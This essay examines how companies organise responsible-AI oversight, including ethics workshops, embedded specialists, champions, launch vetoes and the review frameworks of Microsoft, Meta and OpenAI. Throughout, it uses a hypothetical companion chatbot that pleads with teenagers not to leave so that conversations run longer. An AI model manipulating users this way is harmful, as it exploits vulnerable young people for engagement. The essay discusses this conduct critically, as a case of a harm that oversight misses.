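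A workshop began with a request, typically from a team lead, product manager or other team member. The facilitators discussed the project with that person and wrote a story about a future in which the team's technology raised ethical problems. Over one or two days, the participants played users, regulators, affected communities and people trying to misuse the technology. They then discussed whose interests were at stake and what they were unsure about. Finally, they wrote "Responsibility Objectives", which were specific investigations, design changes or reviews that the team promised to carry out, and added them to the team's usual planning documents.

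In the chatbot case, someone might have role-played a fifteen-year-old trying to stop chatting and go to bed. That might well have prompted someone to check what the chatbot does, though the role-play itself would not have shown it.

According to Lange and colleagues, workshops like these work only if participants trust them. To have that trust, participants need to see a connection with their own work, feel able to disagree with senior colleagues, regard the ethical questions as theirs to answer, believe that the facilitators know the subject, and think that the exercise helps the project. The connection with their own work seems to have mattered most, since interviewees named tailoring the story to the project as the biggest factor in success.

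The facilitators could easily lose a team's trust. In one workshop, the lead facilitator got a detail of the team's system wrong, and several engineers visibly withdrew from the discussion. A colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held, and the engineers rejoined.

In another workshop, a senior manager took over the conversation early on and presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions he had already made. The junior staff said almost nothing. For the next exercise, the facilitators collected written answers before anyone spoke and invited junior members by name to contribute. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged what the manager had said. If he had filled in an intake form that morning, he would probably have left those concerns out.

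The paper lists 24 ways in which workshops fail. In groups of more than 20, for example, people took part less fully and made more superficial commitments than in the recommended groups of 8 to 16. Early facilitators used too much philosophical vocabulary. Teams tended to postpone workshops when a major launch was close, which was when taking part mattered most. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little lasting effect, whereas teams that wrote their objectives into planning documents kept returning to them. Even so, one team had to shelve its objectives after a restructuring changed the project, although other teams remained interested in a presentation and an internal website it had made.

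It is hard to know how much the programme changed Google's products. The facilitators were largely assessing their own work, they did not follow up systematically, and nobody formally measured the outcomes. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this and call their findings hypotheses. The programme was also small for a company of Google's size, with around ten workshops a year, and every team had volunteered.

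### Before there is a product

Advice can also come before anyone has built anything. *Making the Right Thing* tested a way of judging AI ideas at this stage. The researchers put 15 professionals into four teams and asked them to imagine working for an education company. Each team had 90 minutes on Zoom to consider six ideas. A card for each idea showed who would pay for it, use it and run it, who else it would affect, and what data it would need.

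The participants first rated the ideas on their own by answering 15 questions with "high", "medium" or "low". Questions about bias, misuse and harm were mixed in with questions about cost and revenue, and the recruitment material did not mention ethics. Each team then discussed its ratings and placed the ideas on a grid of risk against benefit.

All four teams rated the same two ideas high risk and low benefit. One system would grade teachers using classroom video, test scores and student evaluations. The other would monitor students' faces, eyes and posture during exams for signs of cheating. Participants decided that the grading system's danger to teachers outweighed its financial benefits, even though teachers would neither pay for it nor use it.

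The agreement is encouraging, since these people had never worked together and few knew much about educational technology. But the researchers used a database of AI incidents to come up with risky ideas, so the worst ones may have been easy to spot. People also find it easier to reject an idea when the company is fictional and the idea is someone else's.

One advantage of the method is that it compares several ideas at once. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people rate a design more highly and hesitate to criticise it when it is the only one they see. Advisers in the consultancy model usually see only one product, often when it is nearly finished.

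Screening of this kind could not have found the chatbot's pleading, because the chatbot would not have been built yet. But it might have led the team to question the plan to measure success by how long teenagers' conversations lasted. Participants in the study often wanted to rework an idea instead of rejecting it, and they nearly always changed the business side, not the technology.

Advisers who arrive this early have more options to recommend but no more authority, so the company may not listen. Most participants said they had no part in deciding which new products their employers made. The few who did said that board members and investors often overrode the final decision in favour of ambitious, risky ideas.

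### Are people more candid with someone who cannot block them?

Defenders of the consultancy model can reply that a product team has less reason to hide things from an adviser who can't stop a launch, so people may speak more freely. If that is true, advisers who gained a veto could lose the information they would need to use it well.

The best evidence for this comes from the Google workshops, where participants became defensive when facilitators seemed judgemental. Lange and colleagues give "Are you going to block us for saying this?" as an example of the reaction. In one workshop, an engineer on a computing infrastructure team said that ethics was subjective and asked whether the facilitators had come to impose constraints on the design. The facilitators stopped to explain that the workshop was not meant to punish anyone and that the team would examine its own choices. People who had been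 guarded then joined in more readily.

So fear of being blocked can make people guarded, and reassurance seems to help. But this doesn't show that advisers hear about risks that a gatekeeper would miss, because nobody ran the same workshop with facilitators who held a veto. The facilitators also attributed the infrastructure team's resistance to earlier corporate training that had felt abstract and remote from engineering. Other sceptical participants had been through ethics reviews whose recommendations they found impossible to apply, and they complained that the reviews were useless rather than that they feared them.

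The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues cast some doubt on the argument that product teams will be open with advisers simply because those advisers have no power. Most of the ethics workers interviewed could not enforce a decision, yet product teams still withheld release dates and test access from some of them.

One possible answer is that they could make trouble for a team, by appealing to a lawyer or an executive or by making recommendations that slowed a launch. The workshop facilitators, by contrast, asked for little that the team had not already agreed to give. If so, candour depends on what a team stands to lose by telling someone about a problem, whatever that person's formal powers. This seems plausible, but it weakens the case for advice without power, because people would become less open with advisers as the advice began to affect launches.

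There is also some evidence that required reviews make teams look harder for possible harms. Ahlawat and colleagues report that product teams at companies with a required review expected it and so had to think about possible harms in advance. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies where an impact assessment could send a product to a committee for approval, and they said this process caught things that would otherwise have been missed. These are the views of ethics staff, who have reasons to think well of reviews. A formal process also does not lead to disclosure by itself, as the ignored templates in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* showed.

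Candour would help most when somebody has seen a risk but thinks it irrelevant. The chatbot engineer who regards the pleading as a matter of style might well mention it to a friendly adviser. Candour can't reveal a risk that nobody has noticed, although a good conversation may prompt someone to look. It is also unlikely to help when the product manager is hiding the problem, since she decides whether to book the meeting. A junior colleague might still speak up in a workshop that the manager agreed to for some other reason.

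Even if the adviser learns about the pleading, the product manager may decide to keep it. The adviser can then take the matter to someone with the power to delay the launch, but other product teams may hear about it and become as guarded with advisers as they would be with a committee. If the adviser says nothing more, the chatbot launches unchanged. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, told Ali and colleagues that he left because he could see himself in this position. He realised that if a serious problem came up close to a launch or after it, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistle-blower, and he had no protection.

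## What changes when the specialists work inside the product group?

In the embedded model, a specialist does not have to wait to be consulted or rely on what the product team chooses to show her, but she comes to depend on the people whose work she is supposed to question.

### What a specialist sees from the inside

A specialist in the chatbot group hears about decisions while the group is still debating them. When somebody proposes conversation length as the target for the quarter, she can ask what a chatbot might do to lengthen a conversation. She reads the group's roadmap of planned features, so she knows months ahead that the chatbot will start remembering what teenagers tell it. She can also choose for herself which conversations to read in the raw logs, such as ones in which the user tried to leave.

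An embedded specialist also sees which tests failed and how the team responded. The team can fix the product, or it can loosen the pass mark or drop the test as unrealistic. Reviewers who get only the final results can't tell which of these happened.

This access should help most with risks that nobody has noticed, because she can look for them herself. It should also help when an engineer has noticed something but thinks it irrelevant, since he may mention it over lunch. A manager determined to hide a problem can still meet without her, but it is harder to hide the pleading from someone who reads the logs than to leave it off a form.

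An embedded specialist shares the product group's deadline, so if she asks for an extra week of testing, her own colleagues lose that week. The manager who writes her appraisal also wants to ship the product. If she is the group's only specialist, nobody nearby can check her judgement or tell her that another group has already had the same problem.

Just as NASA's engineers got used to the damaged seals, she may also get used to the chatbot's pleading and stop noticing that it gets a little stronger with each version.

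### Full-time specialists, temporary placements and champions

How much of this applies depends on how the specialist is embedded. A full-time specialist has the most access but also the most to lose, because her whole career is in the group.

In a temporary placement, a central team lends someone to the product group for a few months, for example from prototype to launch, but she still reports to that team. The head of the product group therefore has less power over her, and she can ask her own colleagues for a second opinion. But she needs weeks to learn the product, and she takes that knowledge with her when she goes. If the chatbot starts pleading after a later update, she won't see it. A product manager who dislikes her advice can also wait until she leaves.

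The cheapest arrangement is a champion, a member of the product team who promotes responsible AI work there, usually alongside another job. A champion who is an engineer knows the code better than most specialists would and already has access to it. But she has less time than a specialist and probably less training, and her appraisal mostly covers her main job. In the chatbot group, the champion could be the engineer who wrote the chatbot's instructions, in which case she would be reviewing her own work.

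Staff counts can hide these differences. Microsoft's responsible AI staff grew from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023 (Nguyen, 2024, *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*). People Matters' *Microsoft goes all-in on responsible AI, team now exceeds 400 people* adds that more than half of them worked exclusively on responsible AI. The others, who could have numbered nearly 200, also had other duties.

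### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Earlier that year, Microsoft had closed a team that worked unusually close to its products. The fullest account is Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, whose sources were current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team peaked at about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. According to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, it belonged to the Cognition group, the part of Microsoft's AI organisation that researches and builds AI services. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles and rules. One former employee said that people would read the principles and not know how they applied, and that the team's job was to show them and to create rules where none existed. The team also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing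 game that helped designers imagine and discuss, during development, the harm a product might do.

The team only partly fits the embedded model, because it sat inside an engineering organisation but served several products. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, calls it "central", and the executive who closed it called it a "central hub".

The team's work on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text using OpenAI's DALL-E system, shows how much access the team had. In 2022 it wrote a memo about the tool's risks, based partly on testing. A prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned of harm to artists and to Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer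 an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts can be true if the company made other changes. Either way, the team found the problem by using the product, and somebody else decided how to respond.

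In the same month, a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, explained why in the meeting that Platformer has on tape. He said the pressure from the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high", so much of the team would move to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products had done to society. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same.

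Montgomery also told the staff that the team was not going away but evolving "toward putting more of the energy within the individual product teams". About five months later, on 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. Microsoft made an argument similar to his earlier one in a statement, saying that over six years it had increased the number of people in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice.

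By Microsoft's account, it closed a hub to embed the work more deeply. This is consistent with the pressure for speed, because a company in a hurry may well prefer its specialists to report to the people shipping products. Platformer reported that most of the team transferred elsewhere in Microsoft, but not that they kept doing the same job. A specialist who moves to a product team can keep doing that job only if her new manager gives her time for it. The members who stayed behind said they no longer had enough people to carry out their plans.

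The recording is good evidence of what Montgomery told his staff, but weaker evidence of why his superiors wanted the change. The layoffs were company-wide, and cutting a team of seven with no product of its own would have been an easy way to save money. Some of the criticism also comes from people who had just lost their jobs or their colleagues. Even so, an executive explaining a reorganisation to an ethics team has little reason to exaggerate how much the company cares about speed.

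### Microsoft's champions

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a structure with several layers. A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents sits at the top, led jointly by president Brad Smith and by Scott, whom Montgomery had cited in 2022 as a source of pressure for speed. Selected leaders in each division put policy changes into effect. The champions below them, "embedded across product groups", provide expertise and help teams follow the Responsible AI Standard from day to day.

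Microsoft's *Responsible AI* (2026), an article about the company's own IT division, describes how champions answer questions from teams developing AI and review those teams' impact assessments. When engineers start designing an AI system, they register it in an internal tool and fill in a form naming the champion who should review it. The champion therefore learns about the project early without having to look for it. The engineers may have some influence over who reviews their project, although a small organisation may have only one suitable champion. Central experts also help review sensitive uses and generative AI before release.

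One champion quoted in the article is a principal software engineer. Microsoft advises other companies to follow its example and choose "early adopters and enthusiasts" as champions. Such people are well placed to win over their colleagues, but their enthusiasm for AI may not help them find reasons to delay it.

The article is promotional and gives no example of a champion who found a harm or changed a project. The products it describes are fairly low-risk, such as an agent that tells employees which campus restaurant is serving teriyaki that day. Microsoft's description of the network omits how much working time champions get for this job and whether it counts in their appraisals.

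The network does make working inside a product group less isolating. Since January 2026, a company training programme has held more than 45 sessions on responsible AI, with over 4,000 attendees. The network also gives champions something to cite in an argument. The 2026 report describes a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires teams to prevent human-like behaviour in AI systems and to set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. If the chatbot group were part of Microsoft, a champion could tell the engineer that the pleading was a matter of policy as well as style. She would still have to notice the pleading, and the product manager might argue that the policy didn't cover it.

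### Fairness work beside another job

Champions often have no title. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) is a study of 23 practitioners at 17 companies. Most of the practitioners were data scientists, designers, engineers and product managers who had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. The researchers interviewed 17 of the 23 and held five workshops, which 12 people attended.

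Much of the work was getting colleagues to understand each other. One software engineer said that technical staff mostly looked at a model's output without thinking about how it would interact with real customers. Designers and product managers knew more about customers' worries but often didn't know how to test for them. One product manager turned some of the team's regular progress meetings into joint evaluations, where everyone went through the model's false positives and false negatives for each intended use. A data scientist in healthcare AI worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations. Participants said these exchanges made data scientists more aware of how a model might unintentionally harm users.

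These methods need someone who is there every week. The product manager could repurpose a team meeting because she already ran it.

Some practitioners added fairness to a process that people already respected. One company had rejected a data scientist's checklist for racial bias several times, but it already required every product team to answer a ten-question privacy impact assessment before launching an AI feature. The data scientist made allies in the privacy team, and together they added questions about fairness to the assessment. "We don't have to persuade people to fill out this form," the data scientist said. People from other teams then got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too.

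Mandatory questions solve the consultancy model's problem of finding clients, because even a director who sees no need for a fairness team has to answer them. They don't ensure good answers, and Deng and colleagues do not report what product teams wrote or whether any product changed.

The data scientist who used this tactic thought it might not be sustainable, and wanted senior leaders to pay for fairness work in its own right. A product manager who had done something similar hoped for a separate assessment "eventually". Privacy and fairness can also conflict. For example, a team may need data about race to check whether a model works worse for one racial group, but a privacy reviewer would rather the team did not hold that data. The tactic also requires a strong existing privacy process, and everyone who described attaching fairness checks to one worked at a company with at least 25,000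 employees.

Another tactic was to give each model a score from 1 to 10, because engineers "just don't like low scores", as one product manager put it. Several participants used numbers this way even though they believed the numbers left out much of what mattered.

The work was also easy to overlook, and most of the participants' employers did not count it in annual evaluations. A machine learning engineer wrote teaching materials about fairness in her spare time, and they became standard reading for new employees. She was frustrated that colleagues dodged responsibility for fairness but, as a woman of colour, felt uncomfortable lecturing them about it. When one designer scheduled a second fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the first one hadn't already given them the answer. Work that depends on a volunteer's spare time may stop when she changes jobs or gets tired of it. Since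 everyone in the study had chosen to work on fairness, the study offers little evidence about product groups where nobody has.

### One governance officer and eight colleagues

A small company can embed a specialist without much effort, because there is only one group to join. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies a start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. The company had about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was both a researcher and its AI governance officer, hired to prepare it for the European Union's AI Act. The company's products did not fall into the Act's high-risk categories, but its leaders wanted to be ready in case later ones did.

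The officer's closeness to his colleagues had not been enough to involve them in AI governance. Before the study, that governance existed mainly in his head and in documents that others rarely used.

He first reduced the relevant articles of the Act to 14 requirements. In November 2025 he presented them to three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner in a 90-minute workshop, the most time the company's leaders thought they could spare. The participants split into three groups, wrote down what they already did about each requirement, and proposed what to do next. The whole group then plotted the proposals by effort and impact.

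Some requirements matched what the engineers already wanted. The Act requires automatic logs of what a high-risk system does, and the engineers wanted better logs to investigate customers' complaints, so they installed one system for both purposes. Meeting other requirements took little more than documenting existing practice. For instance, an audit found that the product already made it clear to users that they were dealing with AI.

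The participants were much less keen on technical documentation and formal risk management, which they rated as high effort and low impact. They felt they already spotted risks in their daily debugging, testing and code review, and that a formal process would mainly serve auditors. This is worrying for anyone hoping to find unreported risks, because debugging finds faults that stop a product from working as its makers intend. It would not catch the chatbot's pleading, which works as intended. A formal process can become mere paperwork, but it may be the only time anyone looks for harms that are not bugs.

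After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements "compete with product quality improvements for limited time and resources". Some had nevertheless become more positive about governance, and one wrote that it now seemed "less like a necessary evil". The participants knew that a colleague was running the study and that full anonymity was impossible in such a small group. That makes their agreement about competing resources more convincing, because it was not what their governance officer would have hoped to hear.

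Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the work for eight weeks as the company turned proposals into ordinary tasks in its project management system. They also brought in an outside facilitator, and Papakyriakopoulos had no connection with the company. They warn that an insider's assumptions can hide patterns an outsider would notice. The study shows that engineers cooperate most readily when a requirement helps them build the product they already want. It can't show whether an embedded officer finds more risks than a visiting one, because the workshop's purpose was to turn legal requirements into tasks.

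### Does the company change the specialist?

A specialist who learns this lesson may start to raise only the problems that her colleagues will welcome. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) warn in *Owning Ethics* that technology companies could absorb ethics in this way. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees, most of whom had some responsibility for ethics, and also drew on their own observation of the industry. They found three beliefs that shaped how these "ethics owners" thought about their work.

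The first was meritocracy, the belief that the industry's talented people are the best judges of the problems it causes. It encourages a company to let its engineers assess harm, and they may dismiss a concern as unrealistic. Another was technological solutionism, which treats ethics as a problem that the right checklist or software can solve. A completed checklist can give the impression that ethics "has been done". The interviewees also tended to accept that the market limited what they could ask for. A senior research leader said that if an ethics process seemed to be a roadblock with no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

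In the chatbot group, a specialist who had come to think this way might design a metric for clinginess, help the team get the score under an agreed limit, and recommend a gentler plea that kept most of the extra conversation time. These changes would improve the product, but she would no longer be asking whether a chatbot should try to keep a teenager talking at all.

The interviews support the warning but do not show that it has come true. Metcalf and colleagues write that the commitment to ethics is "at risk of being absorbed", and that it was too early to know how companies would change. They did not follow anyone over time, so they could not tell whether people had formed these beliefs on the job or already held them. Most interviewees had strong technical backgrounds and may have brought the beliefs with them. Fifteen of the 17 were team leaders or other senior staff, and the study did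 not compare specialists inside product groups with those in central teams.

That last gap matters for the embedded model, because advisers outside product groups make the same compromises. Kate, for example, had to sell her advice to product teams and avoided the word "fairness" when she talked to them. Working for the company may be enough to produce this behaviour, wherever the specialist sits. Working inside the product group probably adds to the pressure, because the specialist hears the group's reasons every day and other specialists' reasons much less often, but none of these studies measured the difference.

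It is also hard to tell whether specialists have absorbed the company's priorities or are using its language tactically. In its memo about Bing Image Creator, the Microsoft team wrote about brand damage but may have cared mainly about artists. One of the ethics owners interviewed in 2019 used the company's language to turn away business when she made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for rejecting customers. A better sign of absorption would be that a specialist no longer raises, even in private, harms she can't describe as a cost to the company.

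### The same dispute about privacy

Companies have employed privacy specialists for longer than AI ethicists, and legal scholars disagree about what the privacy specialists achieved. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in their field. They credit companies that put privacy experts in business units, where the experts could influence a product while its design was still open. Waldman, in *Industry Unbound*, studied the everyday work of engineers, lawyers and privacy staff. He found that people who sincerely cared about privacy ended up serving data collection, because their procedures made it look responsible without doing much to limit it. Deng and colleagues cite his book as evidence that technology companies are still far from treating privacy as more than a set of requirements.

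Some of this disagreement comes from where the researchers looked. The people in charge of admired privacy programmes know how they designed them, and have reason to describe them favourably. Staff further down see what happens when a privacy expert's advice would require a product team to give up some data. The two accounts also describe different people at different times, and both could be accurate, because a privacy expert can attend every design meeting while the company goes on collecting as much data as before.

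Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman about whether working inside the business unit gives experts real influence. Bamberger and Mulligan treat early involvement as a large part of what makes privacy protection work, whereas in Waldman's account the company can involve its experts and still get the product it wanted. Interviews alone can't settle this. Researchers would have to compare the data that products collected before and after the experts arrived, or in business units with and without them.

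The answer also matters for the fairness questions that the data scientist added to the privacy assessment. If Waldman is right, product teams may have learned from years of privacy forms how to answer such questions without changing the product.

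## How does a launch veto work, and what brings a product before it?

An embedded specialist can attend every design meeting and still be overruled, because the product team makes the decision. People in these jobs have asked for a rule that a product cannot launch until someone outside the team approves it. Such a rule lets reviewers stop a product they know is dangerous, but whether they learn of the danger depends on how products reach them and what information is submitted with each one.

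### The demand for a veto

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, few of which had any review process. Of the people interviewed, 21 were in the United States, 11 volunteered their time on top of another job, and 14 worked alone instead of in a team.

In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models headed for release, sometimes at risk to their careers, and the company set up a full-time team only after seeing their findings. One volunteer, a data scientist, had seen ethical problems but said more senior people made the decisions and "weren't open for scrutinization".

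Most interviewees, when asked about an ideal future, imagined that companies would require responsible AI reviews and reports before releasing new features. A required review does not necessarily come with a veto, however. Participants called for one at a workshop the researchers later held at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups thought the company should first ask whether an AI system was appropriate at all, and stop work if it was not. They wanted many people to hold a veto, including individual employees, internal committees, investors and board members. Above all, they wanted no other consideration to be able to overrule a decision to stop.

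The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, and their imaginary company had no launch date that a veto could delay. The workshop is good evidence of what frustrated practitioners wanted, but it did not test whether such a veto would work.

The proposal would stop more harmful products, but also more harmless ones. Suppose five people each hold a veto, and each has a 30% chance of stopping a harmful product. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless product, 23% of harmless products never launch and nobody can reverse the mistake, which few companies would tolerate for long.

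The 83% also depends on the five people knowing different things. If they all rely on the same form, filled in by the same product manager, they will tend to miss the same risks, and together they may catch little more than one of them would alone.

### The parts of a gate

A gate is a check that a product must pass before it launches. It has several parts besides the veto, and a company can have a strong veto even if all the other parts are weak.

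| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | The product team's opinion that its product is risky | A fact that other people can check, such as the users' ages |
| What evidence do reviewers get? | The product team's summary | The product itself, raw logs and tests that the reviewers run |
| Who decides? | An executive, after hearing the reviewers' advice | The reviewers |
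| Who may overrule them? | Any senior manager, without giving reasons | One named person or body, in writing |
| What happens at the deadline? | Silence counts as approval | The product waits for an answer |
| Can approval end? | No, it is permanent | Yes, reviewers can reopen the case and suspend the product |

The deadline matters because reviewers are usually busier than the people waiting for them. If the companion chatbot can launch when the committee has not replied within ten days, the product manager may be able to avoid review by submitting it in the committee's busiest week. If it must wait for a reply, she has a reason to submit it early, but an understaffed committee can delay products that nobody objects to.

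Permanent approval is a particular problem for software, which changes after launch. An update three months after approval might add the chatbot's pleading. To catch it, reviewers would need a rule that sends the update back to them, or some way of monitoring the product themselves.

### What an intake form leaves out

A gate stops a harmful product only if the product reaches the reviewers, they find the harm, and their refusal holds. The chance of all three is the chances at each step multiplied together. Suppose that intake forms send half of a company's harmful products to a full review, that reviewers find the harm in 90% of those, and that 90% of their refusals hold. The gate then stops 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%, of harmful products. If nobody could overrule the reviewers, the figure would rise only to 45%. Better intake forms that sent 80% of harmful products to a full review would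 raise it from 41% to 65%, without any change to the veto.

These numbers are invented. At a company whose executives ignore every refusal, fixing the veto would help more. But where reviewers already have some authority, giving them more does little about products they never see.

The form can also fail at the second step, as it did when the chatbot got a full review but the committee still missed the pleading.

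A form works best when its questions are factual. A team has little room to dispute whether a product has users under 18 or retains what they tell it, and somebody else can check the answer. A question like "Could this product harm anyone?" requires judgement, and a team that sees no problem will honestly answer no. One data scientist, for example, told the Carnegie Mellon researchers that the project raised no responsible AI concerns. The consequences of an answer probably matter too, because product managers have a reason to read a question narrowly if ticking a box adds six weeks to the schedule.

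### Microsoft's and Meta's triggers

Microsoft's process uses both types of question. Its Responsible AI Standard requires teams to report "sensitive uses" to the Office of Responsible AI. A use is sensitive if it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Each team has to judge whether its own product meets this definition. A team building a companion for teenagers, for example, ought to see that it could cause psychological injury.

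The central experts who help Microsoft's IT division with sensitive uses also help review its generative AI. There is little room to dispute whether a product uses generative AI, so this second trigger would send the chatbot for review even if its makers thought it harmless. However, helping to review a product is a weaker power than being able to block its launch.

For years, human reviewers at Meta had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before users received them. In May 2025 NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk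 decisions and that people would still handle new or complex ones, but the documents showed that it was considering automation in areas that included AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

There is a reasonable case for automating some of this. A company that changes its products constantly cannot have a specialist study every new button, and doing so would leave less time for more dangerous products. Software also applies the same rule however busy the staff are.

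But the plan removes some chances to find out what a product team has not reported. A human reviewer who reads "re-engagement prompts" can ask what the prompts say. A product can go to a person only if someone recognises that it is new or complex, and a gradual change like the chatbot's may look like neither. The team that left out the risk also gives the final confirmation that the product is ready.

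The questionnaire is a bigger weakness than the automation. An automated reviewer with access to the chatbot could hold a thousand conversations with it overnight, try to end each one, and report when the chatbot pleaded with it to stay. If the reviewer only reads the form, it has no more information than a human reading the same form and is less able to detect suspicious answers.

### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

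Frontier developers publish rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers nearly every part of a launch gate and names the people who decide.

OpenAI puts every frontier model it plans to release through this process, whether or not anyone has raised a risk. The same applies to an AI agent that substantially extends what such systems can do, even if only staff will use it, and to an existing model whose conditions of use change significantly. In unclear cases, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the rules apply. Small updates are covered less reliably, because they come under the rules only if somebody notices that they are unexpectedly capable.

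The evidence is also much better than a questionnaire. Before release, staff run automated tests with thresholds set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, so that refusals don't hide a dangerous ability. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report and can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside evaluators or laboratory studies. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could happen, OpenAI's measures to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

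Even so, OpenAI's reviewers could be misled as NASA's were, because the company's own staff choose the tests and write the reports. The reviewers can ask for more tests, which NASA's internal safety staff could not do, but this is only a partial safeguard because the reviewers have to suspect a problem before they will ask.

The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones, but it cannot block a release. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so a busy or divided committee cannot delay a launch by staying silent.

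The Safety Advisory Group has good access to information but no veto. In terms of the three models, its review is close to a mandatory consultation, and the gatekeeper is the chief executive, who is also responsible for OpenAI's sales and competitive position. The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but a board that learns of a dispute after the launch has lost most of its power to prevent harm.

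A recommendation can still influence the decision. OpenAI has committed to recording the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. A chief executive who ignored a warning would therefore leave a record that colleagues could read. One argument for leaving the decision to the chief executive is that nobody lower in the company can quietly undo it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. The case shows that OpenAI can withhold its own model, but the Safety Advisory Group could not have forced it to.

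OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sounds stricter. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down. But staff have to judge whether the risk is acceptable, so the rule's strictness depends on who makes that judgment. For the details of who decides, OpenAI refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework*.

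The newer document does more to address outdated approvals. It requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If one of those conditions occurs, reviewers have an agreed reason to reopen the case. The company also decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. Neither step obliges it to withdraw a model.

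OpenAI also allows itself to reduce its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, on the grounds that the danger would already exist. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether the company had met them, just after a rival had beaten them to a release.

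### The harms these rules cover

None of these checks would catch the chatbot's pleading. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that makes teenagers a little lonelier every month fails the last three criteria. OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being outside this process.

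The 2026 document adds "harmful manipulation", but its examples are influence operations and election interference, and the severe harms it covers include single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also considers manipulation better handled by monitoring after release than by tests before it. A company could therefore build the chatbot on a model that had passed all these tests. A reviewer would be wrong to treat the model's approval as evidence about the chatbot, although Peter, the product manager who trusted that colleagues had already approved things, might well have done so.

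Narrow rules have advantages, because a committee that has to consider every possible harm may examine none of them well, and few people would want to delay a biological weapons review to discuss a chatbot's tone. But a company that reviews launches against a fixed list of dangers also needs someone whose job is to notice what is missing from the list.

At OpenAI, it became less clear in 2026 who that would be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different senior staff now look after different subjects. Constantin concludes that no single team has the whole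 picture. That may be too strong, since Jain and the Safety Advisory Group presumably see all the results. Specialists may also test their own subjects more thoroughly. But nobody below Jain is obviously responsible for a danger outside these subjects.

### Gates before the launch

A company's own staff may use a model for weeks before its launch review, with access to systems that outsiders never touch. Developers have therefore started checking models earlier.

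OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

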